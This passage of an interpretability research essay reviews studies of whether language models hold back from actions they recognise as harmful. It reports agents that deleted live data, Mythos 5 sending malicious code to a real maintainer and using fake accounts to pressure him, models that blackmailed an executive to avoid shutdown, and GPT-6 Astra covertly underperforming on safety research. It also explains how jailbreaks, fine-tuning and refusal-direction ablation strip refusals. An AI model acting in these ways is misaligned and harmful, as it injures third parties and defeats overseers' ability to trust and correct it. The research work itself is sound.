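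*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (Hahami, Jain and Sinha, 2025) repeated the injection experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and also got a success rate of 20%. But performance collapsed when the model was asked to pick the concept from a list, or when the yes-or-no question was reworded. The model was better at judging how strong the injection was, with up to 70% accuracy compared with 25% for guessing. Someone who has just lost a database is unlikely to word their questions to the agent carefully, so this sensitivity to wording is a serious problem when interpreting the reply.

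A rough calculation shows how much the evidential value of an agent's report depends on the question. Suppose that a state marking the action as harmful was present in half of all incidents, and that agents report it 20% of the time when it was present and 1% of the time when it was absent, roughly as in Anthropic's main experiment. A report would then raise the probability that the state was present from 50% to 95%, while no report would lower it only to about 45%. Now suppose that an angry user asks "You knew this was wrong, didn't you?", and that agents agree 80% of the time if the state was present and 70% if it wasn't. Agreement would raise the probability from 50% to only 53%. All of these figures are assumptions when applied to incidents, because nobody knows the rates for real apologies.

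### Training models to confess

If spontaneous apologies are unreliable, developers can try to train models to give better accounts of what they did. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, they ask it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them, and notes anything it was unsure about. A grader scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting that it cheated.

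Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as inventing facts, ignoring instructions and cheating on coding tests. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because the total includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, the share of violations it failed to confess must be higher. The model often confessed to things its main answer had concealed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest.

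A confession is useful to a company running agents because it can reveal damage that the agent would otherwise have left out of its report. It is weaker evidence about the model's internal states, because a grader can reward only what it can check, and it can check a confession most easily against the transcript. A model could therefore learn to confess well by reading its own transcripts carefully, without gaining any better access to the state in which it acted.

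The method also deliberately rewards confession separately from restraint. A model that cheats and admits it can get full reward for the confession, and nothing in that part of the training makes it less likely to cheat next time. A fluent and accurate confession from such a model is therefore not evidence either way about whether it has an inhibitory signal. Here, a good apology without restraint could result from rewarding the two separately, although Hubbard treats it as the mark of a psychopath.

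### What incidents can establish

The PocketOS case is decent evidence that an agent can have a rule against destructive actions in its context, take a destructive action anyway, and then apply the rule correctly to what it did. Giving a capable model a written rule therefore doesn't guarantee restraint. Crane concludes that system prompts can't be the only protection and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce limits themselves.

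The agent may still have had an internal restraint. The push to finish the task may have outweighed the signal, or a working signal may not have responded because the agent thought the volume contained only test data. The agent's own explanation fits the mistake about test data best, but the agent wrote it after learning what the volume contained.

News coverage makes it harder to tell whether an agent has an inhibitory signal, because it reports failures and leaves out the runs in which an agent stopped to ask a question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent with the signal wrongly deletes data in 1 of every 10,000 risky tasks, and an agent without it does so in 1 of every 100. Over a million risky tasks each, the first would cause 100 incidents and the second 10,000. Both would produce many alarming headlines, and a reader couldn't tell from any single story which agent was involved.

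Incidents could be more informative if the people involved kept complete transcripts. The same tokens produce the same activations, so anyone with the full text and the model's weights could recompute the agent's state just before the delete command, look for a harm signal there and test whether it affected the command. Anthropic has the weights for the agents that ran on Claude. Screenshots of the apology aren't enough, because they leave out most of the text in the model's context when it acted.

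## Experiments comparing what models say with what they do

An incident happens once, and the agent usually describes it only afterwards. In an experiment, researchers can put a model in the same situation dozens of times and record separately what it writes about an action and whether it takes that action. They can also ask the model about the action beforehand, when it doesn't yet know the outcome.

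### Apologies and the next move

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested apologies with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the standard version of their game, each player gets 2 penalty points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets none and the other player gets 10. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

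The researchers told a model how the last round had gone, for example that it had defected while the other player cooperated. The model decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words, and picked a reason such as remorse or repairing trust. It then saw the other player's message and chose its next move. Both players were copies of the same model. The experiments used four models and three sets of penalties, and produced 8,640 game records. In 7,680 of these, the models read about an earlier round.

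This is how often each model cooperated in the next round after an apology that cost it nothing:

| Model | After it alone had defected | After both had defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they read that they had defected, so there are hardly any games without an apology to compare. Claude cooperated less often when it didn't apologise, doing so 41% of the time after defecting alone and 51% after both players had defected. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 94% of the time when it didn't apologise and less often when it did. Mistral also apologised when the other player had cheated it. In all 30 Mistral games without an earlier round, both players apologised and then defected.

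In a second experiment, a model that apologised could also take over some of the other player's penalty points. Offering to take points was a poor guide to whether the model would then cooperate, even though people tend to find an apology more sincere when the person making it gives something up. After defecting while the other player cooperated, Mistral offered to take points in all 30 games, GPT-5.5 in 29, Claude in 14 and Gemini in 8. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated after every such offer, but Mistral did so in only 18 of its 30 games and Claude in 5 of its 14.

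Some of the mismatches look like confusion about the rules. The prompts called defection "Option A", and in one game Claude suggested that both players try "cooperating" on Option A to reduce their penalties, which would have increased them. A model that has mixed up the options can look insincere even when it does what it proposed.

The bigger limitation is that the models never made the choice they apologised for, but were told in the prompt that they had. Claude was in a similar position when it used the log to explain another session's deleted files. Because there was no earlier decision, there was no earlier internal state that the apology could have drawn on. The study can therefore show whether a model's apology predicts its next move, but not whether anything held the model back the first time. It also can't show that apologising changes the next move, because the models chose when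 to apologise.

Defection is also only mildly wrong. An imaginary opponent loses some points, and defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory if the players meet only once. A model that always defects in this game could still refuse to hurt anyone.

### Calling an action harmful and taking it anyway

A more serious gap appeared in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It had given agents a hacking exercise, to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and had left their internet access on. In 10 of 122 runs, UK AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes those 17 to nine of the model's 43 runs, all without the cyber safeguards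 that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. The model had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed the maintainer was a character, its mistake would resemble that of the agent that deleted live files because it took junctions for ordinary folders.

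Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, the software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from the summary and added up to 16 clarifications, stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the internet was real. In some replays, they let the model continue the task while another model made up the results of its commands, so that nothing reached the internet. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the rules of the exercise.

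After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only made preparations. This suggests a true rate above about 89%. The behaviour is hard to explain as an honest mistake about the facts, since the summary included them and the model could state them correctly when asked.

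Sixteen statements about who the target was made no visible difference. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary, however, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. They understandably found those three runs worrying, but the drop is at least as informative, because it shows that the model was clearly able to stop. A written BLOCK verdict had a similarly strong effect in Chen and colleagues' workplace experiment.

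Mythos 5 also gave weak reasons for doubting that the maintainer was real. When the researchers asked, it often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although such files are common among human programmers who use Claude. It argued that a properly designed exercise must have a way in, so this had to be it. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as evidence that its surroundings were fake. The researchers collected 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than Anthropic's less capable models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them well. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably motivated by finishing the task.

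A model's argument that the victim wasn't real could be weak evidence that something in the model counts against harming people, since otherwise there would be no need for the argument. But the researchers suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. Such arguments could then be a writing habit that training rewarded, with no underlying restraint to overcome.

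Mythos 5 was the most extreme case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Asking about harm to a real person partly suggests the answer, as Lemkin's question to the Replit agent did.

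The researchers also built 100 new simulated exercises with the same temptation. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, did so in at most 1%. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never delivered any code, but it mostly reasoned about practical obstacles, so its result is poor evidence of restraint.

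Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues consider the question open. GPT-6 Astra's result is similarly difficult to interpret, because in 89% of runs it wrote, correctly, that the results of its commands were fabricated.

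Järviniemi and colleagues based their analysis on behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions, not on activations. A copy of Anthropic's system card (its safety report on a new model), titled *claude fable 5*, states that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user's sake, and that interpretability analyses of its internals indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". That statement concerns Anthropic's own tests, not the UK AISI incident. If it also holds for the incident, Mythos 5 passes the test of representation, but the statement does not show whether the internal state helps reduce such actions.

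Older models had already raised ethical objections unprompted and then ignored them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 models the job of handling email at a fictional company. Each model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

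Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, gave the approaching shutdown as a reason to do it anyway, and sent the threat. Explicit instructions against such conduct made it rarer but didn't end it. When asked to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 7% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested.

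The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail, and the prompt told it to think about how its situation affected its goals. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary email assistant would blackmail anyone. The scenario is more useful for testing interventions, and Sofroniew and colleagues later used a version of it in their work on emotion vectors. Anthropic ran further simulations in summer 2026 with newer models from six developers. It also cited a real case of coercion, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the graphing library matplotlib who had rejected its code.

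### Working less hard without saying so

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a gap in the other direction, where a model held back without saying so. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research (work to make models more capable). The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

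The tasks were matched, so a simple lack of skill should have lowered both scores. The drop was also associated with ethical doubts about the work. Safety research can look alarming to the model doing it. For example, one task is to teach another model to evade monitoring so that researchers can improve the monitors. The most natural reading is that the model evaluated the work's purpose as objectionable, and that this evaluation reduced its effort but did not appear in its report to the user. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

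An internal evaluation that makes the model less likely to do something objectionable is close to the definition of an inhibitory signal. Such a signal would be unwelcome here, since it covertly hindered research intended to make AI safer. But it would contradict the idea that models only talk about harm and have no internal signal that affects what they do, because in this case the model's behaviour changed without the model saying so.

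The association between doubts and poor work doesn't show that the doubts caused it. The safety description could have changed the task in some other way, for instance by making it less like the coding problems the model had practised on, and the doubts could be a by-product. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so the cause isn't common to all models. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs, but didn't find the exact cause. If the doubts did cause the poor work, that stage strengthened a form of restraint in this model, which is the opposite of what Hubbard claims about later training.

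The scores alone also can't show where in the process the effort fell. The model might have decided early on to do a poor job, or each step might have become slightly less likely to be good. Measuring its activations during both versions of a task could help separate these possibilities.

### Three accounts of the gap

When a model calls an action harmful and takes it anyway, the most obvious conclusion is that it has no inhibitory signal. This is Hubbard's account, in which what the model knows about harm doesn't affect which action it chooses.

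Another possibility is that the signal exists but the push to complete the task outweighs it. Mythos 5's 25 attacks in 25 runs seem to be only weak evidence against this. A working signal should have grown as the clarifications accumulated and made attacks rarer, but such a change is hard to detect when the attack rate is near 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the task adds 8 to the score for attacking, and that the harm signal subtracts 0 at first and 4 after all the clarifications. The logistic formula gives a 99.97% chance of attack at the start and 98.2% at the end. Even at the end, the model would attack in all 25 runs about 64% of the time. If the task added only 4, the same signal would lower the chance from 98% to 50%, which would be easy to notice.

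The model may also judge the harm only when prompted to. A question about harm puts words about harm into the text, and the model can use them in everything it computes afterwards. During a hacking exercise, nearly all the text is about servers, passwords and failed logins, so the model may never evaluate what an attack would do to the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues propose something similar, that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

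Their count of what models wrote while attacking gives this account some support. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the other runs, the models may not have considered such harm, though a model can also register something internally without writing it down. The account doesn't explain the runs that did contain such reasoning, or the blackmail runs in which models raised the ethical problem themselves. The 16 clarifications are also hard to explain, because they drew the model's attention to the real person but had no visible effect. The account can be right only if the model needs an actual question to trigger the judgement.

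Taken at face value, the blackmail runs best fit a signal that was present but outweighed, because the models wrote down the objection and then a stronger reason for going ahead. But a model with no such signal could write the same thing. Characters in fiction often admit that something is wrong just before they do it, and a model trained on a lot of fiction can reproduce that pattern.

The DO NOT ATTACK result is also ambiguous. The strong instruction could have added to an existing harm signal until the total was enough to stop the attack, or prompted a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made. It could also have worked through ordinary obedience in a model with no harm signal. If ethical doubts caused the drop in OpenAI's result, that result is the strongest evidence of the four against a complete absence of inhibition, but it comes from a different model and a different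 kind of task.

The accounts predict different activations during the task, before anyone questions the model. As in the earlier example of the photo backups, intervening on the activations can distinguish an outweighed signal from a missing one, although removing a signal will have little visible effect where the attack rate is already near 100%. If the model judges only when asked, any state that marks the action as harmful should be weak or missing during the task and appear after the question. Different accounts could fit different models, or different runs of the same model.

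Each explanation also suggests a different remedy. If the signal is missing, developers would have to create it through further training. If it is outweighed, they could strengthen it or reduce the pressure to finish the task. If the model makes the judgement only when asked, the software running it could ask before every risky command, which would take little extra compute. But asking might stop working as the task goes on. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it answered that the maintainer was simulated more often as it got further with the task.

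## Measuring whether a model represents harm before it answers

Järviniemi and colleagues had to ask Mythos 5 whether it judged an attack harmful, and the question may have prompted the judgement. Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the model's activations before it starts to answer. Most of this work uses chat requests, such as a request for help robbing a bank, because large collections of harmful and harmless requests already exist.

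### Finding a harmfulness direction

The simplest harmfulness direction, *v*, is a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests, with the activations taken at one layer and one token:

*v* = harmful average − harmless average

They can then score a new request, with activations *h*, by how far it lies along the line from the harmless average to the harmful one:

score = (*h* − harmless average) · *v* / (*v* · *v*)

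The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the products. The score is 0 for a request at the harmless average and 1 for a request at the harmful average.

As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two activations per token. Two harmful requests give (3, 5) and (5, 5), which average (4, 5). Two harmless ones give (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The direction *v* is the difference between the averages, (3, 4). A new request at (3, 3) differs from the harmless average by (2, 2), so its score is (2×3 + 2×4) / (3×3 + 4×4) = 14/25 = 0.56, slightly nearer the harmful average. Adding *v* to a request at (1, 1) moves it to (4, 5) and raises its score from 0 to 1, so the same direction can also be used for steering.

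A request at (7, 0) also scores 0.56. Movement at right angles to *v* doesn't change the score, so two requests can get the same score even if the model represents them very differently.

Researchers also have to choose a layer. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* computes the direction at every layer of an open model and uses layer 15, where it separated the two sets best. The choice of token matters even more.

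### Harm at the end of the request, refusal just before the answer

Earlier work had found a refusal direction, which separates requests that a model refuses from those it answers. Researchers often used it to measure harm too. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 can represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

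Chat software wraps each request in a template, which adds a few tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. When Zhao and colleagues left out the tokens after the request, the models refused harmful requests much less often. A model processes the whole request before it reaches these tokens, so something important for refusal seems to happen while it processes them. The researchers therefore compared two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

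Researchers compared a model's activations at two positions: the end of the request and the end of the chat template that follows it. At each position, they computed one average for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, the harmful requests it answered were closer to the harmful average, and the harmless requests it refused were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model answered or refused them.

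Grouping alone doesn't show what the second position represents. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests that the model might still represent harm there, but incorrectly, which would produce the same groups. Steering harmless requests doesn't settle the question either, because adding either direction makes the models refuse. But the two directions are quite different, with a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

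Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal with a "reply inversion" test. They described a user's request to the model and told it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. A push towards refusing should therefore produce "No", while a push towards seeing harm should produce "Certainly". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

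This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's verdict on a request. The refusal direction's role is less clear. A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected online that a real refusal would be declining to answer the question, whereas "No" answers it. One of the researchers replied that without the forced choice, the model would probably sometimes decline and sometimes answer "No".

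The steering result also needs replication in more models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched steering strength and compared the results with those from random directions. The separation between the directions did reappear in the OpenAI reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, with a cosine of 0.16.

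### The harm reading when a model complies

Zhao and colleagues also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks lowered the refusal reading, but the harm reading stayed high for some kinds. So they built a filter, Latent Guard, that uses the model's own harm reading to classify requests. On jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, it classified 75% correctly with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests.

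Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduced the harm reading as well in most of the models they considered. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method that ties the two directions together, reports that jailbreaks can suppress either one or both. So some jailbreaks may work by making a request look harmless to the model, and others by stopping it from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful.

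Jailbreaks change the text of the request, which makes the readings harder to compare. Changing the model and keeping the request the same avoids this. Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its harm reading. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used ordinary training data.

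Researchers fine-tuned eight chat models, or trained them further, on general instructions, code, maths problems or medical questions. Companies do this to customise models, and it can weaken refusal even if nothing in the data is harmful. After 200 training steps on one set of general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B started writing a plan when asked for help with robbing a bank. After the same amount of training on maths problems, it still refused. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the originals.

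Cao and colleagues fitted a probe to each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. If fine-tuning had erased the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, the probe would have stopped working. The table shows how much of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests remained in versions fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. The column for the end of the request covers all these versions, but the columns for compliance after fine-tuning and for the end of the template cover only those in which refusal weakened by at least 10 points.

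| Model | Harmful requests answered before | Harmful requests answered after | Separation left at end of request | Separation left at end of template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 100–106% | 27–34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 101–103% | 44–53% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 100–107% | 44–49% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18–24% | 103–113% | 33–37% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% | 97–104% | 20–45% |
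| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13–36% | 97–101% | 35–49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 100–102% | 57–76% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% | 100–104% | 41–50% |

At the end of the request, the probe worked about as well as before in every model, including a version of Ministral that answered 92% of harmful requests. The activations had moved, often by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. But most of this movement didn't reduce the separation along the probe's direction, like the move from (3, 3) to (7, 0) in the example.

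The same pattern held for individual requests. On the scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models answered had a median score of 0.95 at the end of the request and 0.39 at the end of the template. The harmful requests they refused scored 0.62 at the end of the template. One request was for tools that collect email addresses from websites. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the request but 0.01 just before the answer, and the model then listed the tools.

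Some of the drop at the end of the template is unrelated to harm. Cao and colleagues ran the same test with a probe for request length. Where refusal had weakened, the length probe kept 58% of its separation at that token, and the harm probe kept 38%. Where refusal had survived, the length probe kept 72% and the harm probe kept 87%, so the harm probe's separation followed refusal more closely. Fitting a new probe to each fine-tuned model raised the 38% to 67%, which suggests that some of the information had been rearranged rather than lost.

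### What else a probe could be reading

A probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly without detecting harm, if the two sets differ in some other way. They usually do, because researchers tend to take them from different collections. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, describes using 450 harmful requests from AdvBench, a safety test, and 450 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of training examples for assistants. Cao and colleagues used the same two collections, among others.

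The most obvious difference between harmful and harmless prompts is vocabulary. The XSTest test set contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. The probes in *False Sense of Security* (2025) wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of such questions, and those in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42%. The second paper's probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set of prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the confidence of a probe for toxic language largely to a few features in the early layers that respond to particular insults.

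Single words can affect what models do as well as what probes detect. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found that all eight models it tested refused more often when harm-related wording was added. Subtracting the direction in which such wording shifts the activations undid 41% to 92% of the increase, while subtracting random directions of the same size changed refusal rates by at most 2 percentage points. This internal state therefore influences refusal, although a word can trigger it.

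The wording of the request is another possible explanation. *False Sense of Security* concludes that probes mostly learn trigger words and the way instructions are phrased, and reports that they did badly on new data whether they read the first, middle or last layer. Hoffend (2025), a student, tried to rule out trigger words by testing Llama-3.1-70B on 300 sets of prompts that avoided them. The model's activations differed more between a harmless and a harmful prompt than between two harmless paraphrases. But one harmless prompt was about which chemicals students should avoid combining, while its harmful counterpart was about mixing bleach and ammonia in a sealed container to produce a lot of gas. These prompts differ in much more than intent, so the larger difference in activations is unsurprising.

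Another problem with Zhao and colleagues' method is that the activations at the last token of a request depend partly on what that token is. A request ending in "bomb" will give different activations from one ending in a question mark, whatever comes before. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction's last token largely explained the harm reading in 71 of 75 training runs. Zhao and colleagues' clustering result is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the last token of the request was the only position they examined that showed the harm pattern in all their models. The reply inversion test is less vulnerable, because steering along a direction that encodes punctuation presumably wouldn't change a model's answer about whether a cake is dangerous.

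Cao and colleagues tried to rule out several of these explanations. Their main result held for 202 pairs of requests matched for word count. It also held when they averaged the activations over the whole request instead of reading only its last token. But even the original models' probes did worse on requests from new collections, ranking a harmful request above an ordinary one 83% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with over 99% on the collections used for fitting. When the harmless requests were written to look harmful, this fell to 67% to 93%.

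Better-designed probes may be more accurate on new data. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) reports that SIREN, a detector that combines activations from several layers, generalised to unseen tests better than separate guard models did. Models seem to represent something about harm that goes beyond vocabulary, but scores near 100% on familiar datasets overstate how cleanly they represent it. A more convincing test would keep nearly all the wording fixed and vary only the danger, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with the dose of Tylenol.

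### From representing harm to holding back

Detecting a harm signal inside a model before it answers is evidence of representation, the first of the four tests. The best evidence for causation is that adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse harmless requests. Testing causation also requires checking whether removing the signal makes models comply with harmful requests. In the reply inversion test, subtracting the direction changed the model's answer to a question about harm, but that doesn't show the model would help someone build a bomb. Experiments that remove the refusal direction or prune weights test refusal more directly.

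Cao and colleagues' comparison shows that a strong harm reading at the end of the request isn't enough to make a model refuse. The reading hardly varied across their 138 models, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the reading fell, and they make no causal claim. Fine-tuning may have weakened the link between the reading and the answer, or strengthened a competing tendency to be helpful. In Chen and colleagues' workplace scenarios, models could similarly identify a forbidden action and still prefer it.

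Reblitz-Richardson tested part of that link in OLMo-3-7B, using 42 pairs of closely matched requests with opposite moral verdicts. The test copied part of the activations from one request into the other and measured how far two internal readings moved, one for refusal and one for moral judgement. Copying only the part along the harm direction produced 33% of the full effect on the refusal reading. Copying 16 directions related to morality in general produced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% on refusal.

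If this is right, OLMo's refusals use only a narrow part of what its moral judgements use, which is close to what Hubbard describes. But the comparison is imprecise with so few pairs, and OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests in one test. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying moral content had about the same effect on the refusal reading (85% of the full effect) as on the judgement reading (79%). Moral judgement and restraint may therefore be fairly separate in OLMo but closely connected in Llama.

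With a fixed threshold, Cao and colleagues' probe caught more harmful requests at the end of the template than at the end of the request, but it also raised more false alarms. At the end of the template, it caught 97% to 99% of harmful requests from new collections and flagged 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. At the end of the request, it caught 27% to 51% of the harmful requests and flagged 1% to 6% of the harmless ones.

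The main weakness of this evidence is how far it generalises. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. More importantly, nearly all this research measures how a model represents a user's request, so it is weak evidence about how an agent represents a harmful action it is about to take, such as deleting `photos_backup` while carrying out a harmless request.

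A few results concern what the model itself writes. *HARC* reports that models can recognise harmful content while producing it and still not stop. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes probes for harmful behaviour in models that misbehaved as a result of fine-tuning. The probes scored between 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and probes trained on one model also worked better than chance on the others. Probes for harm in users' requests score higher on familiar collections, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

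## Disabling parts of a model to separate recognising harm from producing it

A probe can show that a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but not what the model would do if it could not tell them apart. Researchers can test this with ablation, which disables parts of the model, much as neurologists have long learned from brain injuries.

### What a dissociation shows

*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example. People with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while people with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it.

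These opposite patterns form a double dissociation, like the contrast between autism and psychopathy described earlier. Either group alone might only show that one ability needs more of the brain than the other. Suppose both abilities use the same network, and speaking needs 80% of it while understanding needs 50%. Losing 30% would end speech but spare understanding. Any damage that ended understanding would also end speech, so the second group of patients rules this explanation out.

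A double dissociation in a language model is good evidence that two abilities depend on the weights in different ways, but weaker evidence that the model has a "harm module" and a "restraint module". *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can also appear in distributed systems such as artificial neural networks, which need not contain separable parts.

### Refusal as a gate

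Refusal is the best documented inhibitory mechanism in language models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each, they found a single direction that largely controlled refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing most of the harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

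Anyone with access to a model's weights can therefore weaken its refusals by changing its internals. Removing the direction barely changed other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge without it and 79.9% with it.

This result meets the test of causation both when the state is added and when it is removed, but it is less clear what the state represents. Arditi and colleagues warn that their "refusal direction" might represent "harm" or "danger", and the model's answer about yoga would fit that reading. Zhao and colleagues later found a separate harmfulness direction, but only by looking at an earlier token.

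The single-direction account is also too simple. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including refusals of requests that involved crime or hate speech, were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities, or addressed it as if it were a person. In Gemma 2, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Repeated samples of the same kind gave cosines of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

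Steering with any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect. At full strength, each made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the reason Gemma gave for refusing. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, Gemma replied that it had no body, that it didn't understand the question, or that stealing was wrong, depending on the direction.

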